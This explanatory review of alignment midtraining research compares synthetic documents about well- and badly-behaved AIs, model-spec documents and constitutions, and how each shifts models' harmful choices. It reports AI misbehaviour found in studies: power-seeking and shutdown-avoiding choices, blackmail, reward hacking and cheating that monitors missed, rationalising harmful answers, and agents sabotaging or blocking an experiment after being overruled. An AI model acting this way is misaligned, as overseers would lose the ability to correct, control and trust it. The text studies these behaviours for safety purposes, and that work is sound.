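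The idea rests on the same kind of weighted average that explains conditional training. In an invented example, a base model is told that it is an AI and assigns a 40% chance that the text is about a scheming machine and 60% that it is about a dependable assistant. If the machine would take a harmful action 90% of the time and the assistant 5% of the time, the model should choose the harmful action about 39% of the time. Extra documents about dependable AIs might cut the chance of the scheming machine to 5%, which would lower the rate of harmful actions to about 9%. New text could therefore change a model's behaviour without removing anything it has learned about bad AIs.

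The problem could grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a warning from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic that models may one day consider themselves superhuman AIs, which existing text seems to portray much more negatively than ordinary assistants.

### Good examples, bad examples and no examples

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text with nearly all discussion of AI removed. The remaining two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. The researchers released the paper in January 2026 and presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, later that year.

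For the test, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them harmful. The harmful action would help an AI pursue almost any goal of its own, for example by giving it power or preventing its shutdown. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' specification or make it appear to comply while being loyal to the AI's own values.

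For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 synthetic documents in which an AI faced a similar choice and acted well, and about as many in which it acted badly. They included news stories, research papers and film summaries. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook. The researchers generated no documents for these, so they can be used to test whether the effect carries over to new situations.

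The table gives the percentage of harmful choices. The post-training columns are for models with a system prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, article questions | After post-training, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
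| Removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Ordinary, plus bad examples | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Ordinary, plus good examples | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

Among the base models, adding good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to the textbook questions. Bad examples added six points on the article questions and nothing on the textbook ones. Removing text about AI helped, but much less than adding good examples. O'Brien, a co-author, later said this was why the team did not make filtering a central recommendation. O'Brien thinks self-fulfilling misalignment is real but is unsure whether it is the most important risk.

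The filter was also too broad to show that negative portrayals of AI cause the harm. It removed any document containing even one term such as "transformer" or "OpenAI", which amounted to 9.3% of the pretraining text. On a personality test, the filtered model's answers were closer to random than the other models', probably because it had learned so little about what an AI system is. The fall from 45% to 31% therefore measures the effect of removing nearly all discussion of AI, both positive and negative.

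Some of the harmful choices behind the 45% figure may come from a bias towards one answer position. The researchers asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, and the model trained on ordinary text had the strongest position bias. The questions are also easy for a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the harmful action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. This confirms that the researchers labelled the options sensibly, but a test with such obvious answers gives little evidence about harder cases.

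### What survived post-training

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, with data from Olmo 3, but this post-training did not erase the difference. With the system prompt, the model trained on ordinary text made harmful choices 34% of the time and the model trained on good examples 9%. Without a system prompt, the figures were 35% and 13%.

Post-training reversed the effect of the bad examples. The model that saw them throughout pretraining ended up with a rate of 21%, well below that of the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier to correct in post-training, much as 4chan text made toxicity easier to suppress. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of training, the rate after post-training was 42–43%.

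The post-training was a fairly weak baseline. Its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous information, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. A fairer comparison would include post-training examples of the same risks. The researchers also left out reinforcement learning, Constitutional AI and deliberative alignment. With the same system prompt, OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary open model, made harmful choices 8% of the time, compared with 13% for Olmo 3 7B and 19% for Llama 2 7B. These models differ from the four models in many ways, including how much text they trained on, but OLMo 2's score suggests that a model can do well on this test without the special documents.

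The model's average score on seven tests of ability fell from 49% to 45% when the documents with good examples were included throughout training, and to 47% when they were added late. Most of the larger drop came from two reasoning tests, ARC Easy and PIQA, where scores fell by 11 points each. Adding the same documents to the filtered text left both of those scores almost unchanged, but accuracy on school mathematics fell by 11 points. These inconsistent changes may be partly chance, but the researchers could not afford to check by repeating the training runs, which cost about $35,000 each.

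### Adding the documents late

Pretraining a model from scratch for every new set of documents is impractical, so the researchers also tried adding the good examples later. One version added them only in midtraining, the last 9% of base-model training. Another added them after ordinary pretraining and midtraining, in a further billion tokens of training, half of them synthetic.

| When the good examples came | Synthetic tokens | Base model | After post-training, no system prompt | After post-training, with system prompt |
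|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Final billion tokens only | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |

The paper reports that adding synthetic documents only during midtraining, the final billion tokens, captures most of the benefit of spreading them through the whole of training, with less than a tenth of the synthetic text. Midtraining achieved about four-fifths of the full improvement with the system prompt, but about half without it.

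This comparison changes the timing, concentration and number of documents at once. The late documents came closer to the start of post-training, but in the last version they also made up half of the text instead of 1%. The model with documents throughout was trained on many more of them. The results show that adding documents late and in high concentration works well on this test, but they don't show whether the timing or the concentration is responsible.

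Geodesic Research, the Cambridge non-profit behind the study, has since moved from full pretraining to midtraining. This lets it start from larger open models, and the leading AI companies have told it that midtraining is easier for them to adopt. Geodesic now says alignment pretraining is not a "one-size-fits-all solution".

### What later training did to the models

The researchers tested whether benign fine-tuning would undo these gains by training the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. Each model's rate of harmful choices stayed roughly where post-training had left it. An earlier draft of the paper, based on about 120 million tokens, had reported that some models drifted back towards their rates before post-training. In the newer test, the models trained on good examples kept their lower rates, but the model trained on ordinary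 text did not drift either, so there was no sign that the good examples made models more resistant to change.

Changing the pretraining text gave no protection against emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers fine-tuned each of the four models on dangerous medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, and no version of the pretraining text was consistently better. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model pretrained with good examples and fine-tuned on risky financial advice recommended absolute censorship.

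### OpenAI's test on a larger reasoning model

In March 2026, Tomek Korbak, who had led the 2023 PHF experiments, and colleagues at OpenAI tried the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one copy of a pretrained model on about 340 million tokens of good examples and another on the same amount of bad examples. A third copy skipped this step. They then used SFT and reinforcement learning to train all three to reason about mathematics, code and related questions. They left out safety training so that it would not hide the effect of the documents.

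On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy given good examples did best, the copy given no documents came second and the copy given bad examples did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three copies made far fewer harmful choices than the 6.9-billion-parameter models.

The order did not hold in seven chat evaluations, including tests of compliance with OpenAI's model spec and of deception in conversations based on real ChatGPT traffic. The copies with good and bad examples scored about the same on five. The copy with good examples did better on an adapted blackmail scenario, and the copy with bad examples did better on a benchmark of difficult choices affecting people's well-being. Both matched or beat the copy without documents on all seven.

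In the agentic evaluations, where models could secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, average scores did not differ significantly. Models trained on good examples did best in tests for collusion between agents and for falsifying logs, but worst in a test that involved checking long documents.

The copy trained without the documents is an imperfect baseline because it did not train on 340 million tokens of ordinary text in their place. Some of the improvement on the chat evaluations could therefore come from the additional training rather than from the subject of the documents. This does not affect the comparison between good and bad examples, which is the better test of self-fulfilling misalignment. That comparison found no consistent difference beyond the original questions.

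In a public response, the Geodesic researchers pointed to good results on a few tests that resembled their documents. They also said they had put the dataset together in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that they expected better documents to do more for agents.

### Were the documents too close to the test?

The results could come largely from practice on the test, since each article question had thousands of training documents about nearly the same dilemma. The textbook questions only partly address this concern, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote those too, in the same two-option format and about the same general risks.

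Tice and colleagues tried two other sets of documents that were less similar to the test questions. One consisted of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The other told stories about a virtuous character identified by a new token, and the researchers then told the model that it was that character. Both did much worse than the original documents, and the researchers accept that the main reason may be that they resembled the test less. They also note that most of a novel's words describe plot and scenery, so the model gets less information about AI behaviour from each page.

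OpenAI's results fit this explanation, since the benefit shrank as the evaluations became less similar to the documents. An experiment in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) also fits it. The researchers invented a world in which AIs choose crews for trading ships. Some of the documents described AIs that obeyed a charter with seven rules. During fine-tuning, the researchers demonstrated only five. In GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, the documents raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53%. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions.

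A larger follow-up, *Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026), had a more hopeful result. The researchers added documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution to the midtraining of a 120-billion-parameter model. Its blackmail rate was about 18 percentage points lower than that of a model without the documents, both immediately after midtraining and after later fine-tuning on mathematics. The documents taught general values, so this result is less likely to come from practice on the test. But the advantage disappeared after SFT in tests that put the model under pressure or made two values conflict. The researchers did not test whether the same material would work as well in SFT.

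Anthropic has reported good results with related methods, but those methods teach a model its principles as well as showing it well-behaved AIs.

### Does reinforcement learning remove the effect?

Unlike Tice and colleagues' models, OpenAI's model went through extensive reinforcement learning. Its scores on most of the chat evaluations rose during this stage, whichever documents it had started with. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what it does in thousands of tasks, and a description of how other AIs behave may have little influence by comparison. But OpenAI's model also differed in size, in how much text it had already processed and in its use of reasoning during the tests. The documents probably made up far less than 1% of its training, and OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

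The shipping experiment isolates the training method better. Baines and colleagues taught models either to follow the charter or to maximise profit, then fine-tuned them on decisions where the same choice served both motives. After SFT, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model that had trained on the charter documents followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control model. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of decisions, without written reasoning, the advantage was only eight points. A version that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the more profitable crew.

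Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), like reinforcement learning, can override the effect of the documents. After SFT, the GLM model trained on 190 million tokens of charter documents obeyed the charter in 90% of decisions where the charter conflicted with profit. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2%) with decisions that clearly favoured profit, compliance fell to 13%. In conversation, the two versions of the model were equally accurate about the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a developer who only asked about the model's values would have missed the change.

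Profit and the charter were invented motives with no support elsewhere in the training data, so they may be easier to remove than ideas about AI that appear across the web. Even so, the experiment shows how little contrary evidence in a fine-tuning set is needed to remove a motive. Real post-training data comes from many sources, and 2% of its examples could easily reward the wrong motive.

### The examples or the topic?

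The self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis predicts that documents about bad AIs should make a model behave worse. OpenAI found that a model trained on them often behaved better than one trained on no such documents, and suggests that both sets of documents worked by making alignment a more prominent subject for the model. A model that has learned to recognise deception or sabotage might then learn to avoid it more quickly during reinforcement learning. In response to the test, Geodesic accepted that this probably explains most of the effect.

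On Tice and colleagues' questions, adding examples of AIs behaving well late in training lowered the base model's rate of harmful choices to about 1%, while adding examples of AIs behaving badly raised it to 74%. Both sets covered the same subject, so prominence cannot explain the difference. What the AIs do in the examples therefore matters, at least in situations close to those in the documents. The topic may matter more in situations further away. It is also possible that prominence only helped the models recognise tests.

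*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) offers a different account of when documents work. Jose and Stastny studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Earlier work had found that models that learn to cheat can become broadly misaligned. It had also found that the misalignment does not spread if developers tell the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable in this case.

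Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could replace that prompt. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, and held to this view in debates and under hostile questioning. The researchers then trained it to cheat on coding problems. The documents made the model more misaligned, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without having seen them. The prompt still prevented the misalignment.

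In another experiment, the researchers used documents to link reward hacking with ethical opinions that had no obvious connection to it. Models that learned to cheat then adopted those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. This could explain why good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment in Tice and colleagues' models. However, the Llama model had already been post-trained, and documents might change associations more in a base model.

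A Geodesic follow-up avoids the old associations by introducing a new mode, marked by a new token. Young describes how the researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs can be misaligned in this mode but are aligned outside it. The researchers wanted to confine bad behaviour learned later to that mode, and they report that misalignment did generalise selectively. O'Brien described early results from a similar approach as modestly positive and not yet ready for production.

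A more basic objection is that an AI that behaves well in a story may be trustworthy, or may be waiting for a better moment to act. If both kinds of AI would behave identically in every document, the documents cannot change the odds between them. One reply is to write stories in which AIs pass up many chances to seize power. If the odds start at 3 to 1 in favour of a trustworthy AI, and a deceptive one would take each chance with a probability of 10%, the odds rise to about 25 to 1 after the AI passes up 20 chances. But a deceptive AI that acts only when it is certain that nobody is testing it might also pass up all 20. None of the tests here could distinguish such a model from a trustworthy one.

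### Is it better to start early or finish late?

When Tice and colleagues first released their results, one critic suspected that the content of the documents mattered more than when the model saw them, and proposed giving an ordinary pretrained model the same documents just before post-training. If that worked as well, the study would be evidence for using those documents, but not for including them in pretraining. The researchers agreed that the experiment was worth running, but gave two reasons for adding the documents during pretraining anyway. The last steps of training are valuable because further fine-tuning often damages a model's abilities, and a model that starts post-training with good tendencies may be less likely to acquire a harmful goal and then hide it.

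The late-insertion tests in the final paper are a partial version of the proposed experiment, and their results mostly support the critic. With the system prompt, inserting documents only in the final billion tokens worked as well as including them throughout training. Two later studies tested timing more directly, and the results differed by type of behaviour.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of a partly trained one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on 500 million tokens of different text just before SFT. One copy received ordinary web text and another received harmful scenarios with unsafe answers and critiques of them. After SFT, the two refused harmful requests about equally often. The same DPO stage then reduced the refusal rate by 32 percentage points in the copy trained on web text and by 24 in the copy trained on harmful scenarios.

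When the researchers gave a model both safety text and web text, the safety text protected refusals only if it came last. A copy trained on discussions of AI alignment and how models should behave gained little or no protection, so such text can't be assumed to help with every kind of safety. The benefit also nearly disappeared when the final 500 million tokens were only a few hundredths of a percent of what the model had already processed. That would be a serious limit for large models, which train on trillions of tokens.

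The strongest evidence for starting early comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026). The researchers inserted short comments in the assistant's voice into about 10% of the pretraining documents, rather than describing AIs from the outside. In each comment, the assistant considers the preceding text in light of a written constitution. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining and another only at the end. Both models learned from exactly the same tokens, unlike the models that Tice and colleagues compared.

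A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, chose the risky action in moral dilemmas 19 percentage points less often when it saw the comments early than when it saw them late. The training had not targeted these dilemmas, and seeing the comments late worked no better than seeing none. In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gap was only about four points. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resistance to jailbreaks, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' results on refusals.

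Early comments reduced risky choices when post-training used the same kind of first-person reflection, but most of that advantage disappeared when it used ordinary example answers. This may help explain why Tice and colleagues found so little benefit from starting early, since their post-training had no special connection to the documents. Minder and colleagues also measured values from the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. They have not yet tested whether the early advantage survives reinforcement learning.

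## Does it help to teach a model its principles before fine-tuning?

The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* showed AIs making good choices but did not explain the principles that the model itself should follow. Model spec midtraining (MSM) adds that explanation by training the model on generated documents that discuss a model spec and the reasons behind it. Developers then fine-tune the model on conversations in which an assistant follows the spec. Li and colleagues, at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, introduced the method in *Model Spec Midtraining* in May 2026. They found that it nearly eliminated harmful behaviour in the agentic misalignment evaluation. Later studies have had more mixed results, which seem to depend heavily on the training that follows MSM.

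### How documents can settle what examples leave open

Example conversations usually fit more than one explanation of the assistant's behavior. Suppose an assistant says it prefers cream cheese to Brie. It might value affordable things or American things, or it might just like cream cheese. Fine-tuning on such conversations does not determine which of these preferences the model learns.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs that endorsed the same cheese preferences for different reasons, affordability in one and loyalty to America in the other. They trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. The affordability model's answers then favored cheaper and more accessible art, transport and fashion. The other model gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Models trained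 only on the documents showed the intended values less strongly, so both stages contributed.

A simple calculation shows why the documents could matter so much. If $v$ is a possible value and $D$ is the set of fine-tuning examples, then

$$P(v \mid D) \propto P(v)\,P(D \mid v).$$

When affordability and patriotism predict the cheese choices equally well, the examples don't change the odds between them, so if the documents have set those odds at 9 to 1 in favour of affordability, they stay there. A neural network does not literally do this calculation, but the calculation suggests how fragile the effect could be. One extra example that is nine times as likely under patriotism would make the odds even, and a second would make them 9 to 1 in favour of patriotism. This fits the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which a model abandoned its charter after 2% of the examples favoured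 profit.

Training a model on documents about a set of rules, then fine-tuning it on examples of some of them, may also fail to teach it to follow the rest. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They trained models on documents about the language, then fine-tuned them on code that demonstrated four of its rules. During fine-tuning, the models used four other rules, which only the documents covered, less often. This happened at every size from 12 billion to 110 billion parameters. The examples may have taught the models that Python 4 code doesn't follow those other rules. The rules also have no common purpose, whereas affordability connects cream cheese with a cheap train ticket.

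### From single answers to office scenarios

For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. In it, they explain how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. They also draw on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data consisted of single questions and answers, unlike the long email scenarios in the agentic misalignment evaluation.

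| Training | Harmful actions, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful actions, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 68% | 54% |
| SFT on answers with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| MSM, then SFT | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a baseline modelled on deliberative alignment, but with only the SFT stage and no reinforcement learning. MSM beat it by 43 percentage points on the older model and by seven on the newer one, which was already much better at learning from written reasoning.

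MSM followed by SFT on answers alone also beat the baseline on both models. This could help developers who read a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour, since they may not want to train that reasoning directly in case the model learns to write what they hope to see.

Li and colleagues then varied the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000, always using 41 million tokens of documents. With MSM, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many examples to do as well as it did without MSM. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and a tenth as many with it. These ratios exclude the documents, and each data point comes from a single training run.

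MSM's advantage disappeared when Qwen3-32B was trained on the largest sets of answers with reasoning. Its rate of harmful actions then approached zero with or without MSM. The test may have become too easy to show a remaining difference, or MSM may add little to extensive reasoning training. Li and colleagues say that harder tests are needed to find out.

The results are also weaker evidence about timing than the word "midtraining" suggests. In an online discussion of the paper, one of Li and colleagues said that the office tests started from models already trained as assistants, because the team wanted to know whether MSM could improve production models. Only the cheese experiment clearly followed the intended order. A commenter argued that the order could matter a great deal, because a base model with no self-concept might absorb the spec as a description of itself, while a model that already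 has a concept of itself as an AI in training might treat the spec as a role to play. Training one model on the documents before assistant training and another on the same documents afterward would test this.

### Are reasons better than rules?

OpenAI's model spec relies more on explicit rules, and Anthropic's constitution more on explaining values. Li and colleagues used MSM to compare the two styles. They wrote three specs with the same five rules. One stated only the rules, another added the reasons for them, and a third split them into many detailed rules to match the length of the version with reasons. They used the same amount of training data for each.

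Adding reasons and adding detail both reduced agentic misalignment. The clearest difference between them was in what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets a safety rule to justify doing harm:

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with more detailed rules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

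This is good evidence that a bare list of rules is a poor choice for MSM. It is weaker evidence that explanations beat detailed rules, since the gap on the newer model is only two points. Replacing explanations with more detailed rules also made little difference in the SIGMA experiments.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no clear benefit from giving a model reasons for its rules. They trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions, each with rules about avoiding harm, being honest and not gaming evaluations, and with preferences for America and certain cheeses. One constitution gave no reasons. Another told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from the preference for America, saying, for example, that the model should avoid harm because American leadership in AI depends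 on the world's trust. Training used documents, then SFT, then reinforcement learning with a judge that checked answers against the constitution.

The models learned the reasons they were taught. When asked to explain a choice, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America. But all three behaved much alike on tests of honesty and misalignment. In the agentic misalignment evaluation, the first two took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original gpt-oss-20b, and the third did so about as often as the original.

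Khursheed and colleagues then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests that had been turned into maths problems. All three learned to comply and usually argued their way around the rule against harm. One model reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Such arguments came before 92% of the harmful answers from these models, compared with 34% for gpt-oss-20b after the same training. Giving reasons for the rules did not make the arguments less common.

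The two studies tested different things, since Li and colleagues never rewarded their models for breaking the rules. The quality of the reasons may matter too. Li and colleagues explained at length why self-preservation can lead to bad decisions, while an appeal to national advantage does little to help a model decide what counts as harm. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model on each constitution, so they could have missed a modest effect.

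### Why good examples were not enough for Claude

Anthropic has used similar ideas on its production models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published three days after the MSM results, Kutasov and colleagues trace the blackmail problem to a gap in the Claude 4 models' training. Most of the alignment data was RLHF on ordinary chat without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar workplace scenario, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in stories. In a scenario about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI had a name other than Claude.

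The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had a chance to do something unethical and did not take it. Although the transcripts closely resembled the test, the average rate of harmful behaviour across three scenarios (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

The researchers then had the model produce new answers with extra instructions to think about its role, act openly and leave final decisions to people. As in Self-Align, they removed these instructions before training. The new transcripts showed the model declining to cheat and also explaining its ethical reasons in text visible to the user. Training on the best version reduced the rate to about 3%, and expanding that version to 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

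A set of conversations totalling only 3 million tokens worked equally well, although it looked nothing like the test. In each one, a user faces the dilemma and asks Claude for advice. One user runs security for a power grid and wants automated defences to act on more of the network without human approval, because attacks are coming faster than the staff can handle. Claude declines to choose a new limit, asks what caused an earlier blackout, and suggests letting software act alone only when the action is easy to reverse.

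To create this data, Claude drafted each conversation and then rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant part of the constitution. Without this final rewrite, the trained model's rate of harmful behaviour was 19%, almost as high as before training. The procedure is similar to the critique and revision used in Constitutional AI, but a much more capable model does the revising.

The two datasets also differed in how Claude produced and improved the answers, so the comparison between 3 million and 85 million tokens does not show that advice is inherently 28 times more efficient than practice on the test. More importantly, the advice data gave the best overall score on Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers many other situations. Training on test-like scenarios reduced blackmail without improving that score.

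### Teaching the constitution through documents

Kutasov and colleagues also used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to teach models the constitution. Claude proposed about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, divided them into thousands of subtypes and wrote several documents for each. Other copies of Claude rewrote the drafts and scored them for consistency with the constitution. Some documents were critical of the constitution because the researchers wanted a realistic range of opinion.

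Kutasov and colleagues compared these documents with the same material turned into questions and answers. The documents taught the facts of the constitution better and led to fewer invented details. The researchers suggest this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while chat training mostly teaches them how to use facts they have already learned. Training on answers about unfamiliar facts might teach an assistant to make things up.

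Adding about 12,000 fictional stories also reduced harmful behaviour, by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios. In the stories, an AI sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation, and the narration describes its thoughts. The researchers do not know whether the psychological themes were necessary or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

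Training on a large set of constitutional documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% in the earlier experiments because those averaged results from three scenarios and began with a finished Claude model. In this experiment, the researchers trained a base model on the documents and then gave it a small amount of generic chat training. In a related experiment, the blackmail rate was still falling as the dataset approached 350 million tokens.

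Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to blackmail less, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they think. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn what character it is supposed to have without fully identifying with it.

### What reinforcement learning still has to do

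Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the effect would last by preparing four versions of a smaller Claude model. One had only generic SFT. The other three had also trained on the constitutional documents, and two of those had higher-quality SFT data about harmlessness or Claude's values. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. They report in a shorter account that the more aligned versions stayed ahead throughout.

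This was a favourable test, because the rewards encouraged much the same behaviour as the documents. It shows that the effects of the two kinds of training can add together, but not that the effect of the documents would last if the rewards encouraged different behaviour.

Anthropic now uses three steps to align its production models: synthetic document fine-tuning on constitutional documents, supervised fine-tuning on high-quality answers to difficult questions, and reinforcement learning in varied situations. Even superficial variety helped. Adding tool definitions and more complex instructions to chat exercises made the model improve faster on the office scenarios, although the exercises never required the tools.

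Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has never resorted to blackmail in the original evaluation, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios, so the evidence for the newer methods begins with Opus 4.5. But Anthropic changed many parts of its safety training at once, so it is unclear from the production scores how much the documents contributed.

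Kutasov and colleagues say that these methods do not replace good reinforcement learning. They do not claim that a model taught its constitution would resist learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Developers still have to make the rewards agree with the constitution and monitor the model during training.

Khursheed and colleagues tested that situation directly, using coding exercises that a model could pass by cheating. The original gpt-oss-20b's cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on a set of impossible programming problems, and the models first trained on a constitution learned to cheat too. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions about the constitution did not help. On simple writing tasks, however, the constitution-trained models cheated about half as often as gpt-oss-20b. But on one set of coding problems, AI monitors caught a smaller share of the constitution-trained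 models' cheating than of gpt-oss-20b's.

A model with a perfect score on blackmail tests may still take other unauthorised actions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a fictional AI laboratory where the team was about to remove a model's ability to say that it withdrew consent. The agent had already objected, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. None of the Claude models sabotaged it secretly, but several blocked or changed the experiment without permission and then told the team. Claude Opus 4.5 did this in eight of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in two. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so the figures are not a fair ranking, but they show that models trained with Anthropic's newer methods may still act on their own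 judgement against instructions.

### Does the document stage add anything to good fine-tuning?

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to reproduce the approach with Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote a document describing desirable traits, midtrained the model on texts about a Gemini with those traits, and fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated them. Four tests differed from the training data. In one, the model played a therapist whose client became increasingly delusional. In another, an AI auditor spent five turns trying to make it violate a trait.

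SFT improved the results on all four tests. Midtraining improved most of them, often adding to the effect of SFT, but it was much harder to get right. The team spent weeks without a positive result, and some attempts badly damaged the model's abilities. Early versions could list the traits when asked but did not reliably show them in conversation, so a model's ability to describe its spec is not good evidence of how it will behave.

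The team's experience suggests that the quality of the spec and the data matters a great deal, although the team did not test each change separately. When the spec was a short list of traits, the resulting documents forced those traits into every situation. A fuller description that explained how to balance the traits and when not to apply them worked better. The SFT data could cause similar problems. One model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?" after training on many examples of an assistant asking sensible clarifying questions.

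Other evidence suggests that SFT alone is sometimes enough. Jose and Stastny describe an earlier study in which Khursheed and colleagues used models trained to comply with every request. SFT on a constitution made these models behave better in general. Adding SDF did not improve them further, and in some contexts the models with SDF behaved worse. The document stage is therefore most likely to help when the fine-tuning examples are few or ambiguous, as in the MSM experiments, and when developers have put a lot of work into the documents.

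### Why did OpenAI find so little?

OpenAI's test of the *Alignment Pretraining* documents found no consistent benefit outside questions close to those documents. It differed from Anthropic's experiments in several ways at once:

| | Li and colleagues | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a spec and its reasons | Discussions of a constitution, and stories | Invented AIs choosing well in particular dilemmas |
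| Amount | 41 million tokens | Up to about 350 million | 340 million |
| Later training | SFT on answers that follow the spec | Generic or safety-focused SFT, in some tests followed by harmlessness training | SFT and reinforcement learning on maths, code and reasoning, with no safety training |
| Main tests | Office scenarios | Office scenarios and a broad automated assessment | Multiple-choice, chat and agentic tests |

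The amount of text is unlikely to be the explanation by itself, since Li and colleagues got large effects from about an eighth as much. OpenAI's model may have needed more text than the Qwen models did, but more documents of the same kind might not have helped, because base models in *Alignment Pretraining* usually reached their final rate of harmful choices early in midtraining.

The content of the documents is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's documents did not teach the model about its own spec, and OpenAI lists doing so among the ideas it has yet to try. The contrast is limited, however, because OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, and Kutasov and colleagues reduced harmful behaviour with 14 million tokens of stories about fictional AIs. Teaching a model its principles is not sufficient either. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model on its constitution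 without improving its behaviour in the office scenarios, although their constitution had no rule about accepting replacement, a central subject of the spec used by Li and colleagues.

The later training may matter most. Li and colleagues found that documents alone were far less effective than documents followed by examples. Kutasov and colleagues used either light chat training or rewards that supported the same values, whereas nothing in OpenAI's later training connected the documents to the assistant's behaviour. Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect of the charter in the shipping experiment.

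The choice of tests also makes the disagreement look larger. Good examples did help in OpenAI's blackmail scenario, which agrees with Anthropic's findings. That was the only chat test on which OpenAI's models did not improve during reinforcement learning. Documents may have the most influence where later training has taught the model little about how to act, which would explain both sets of results. If so, they would be useful for situations developers did not anticipate, but less useful for correcting a habit that training rewards.

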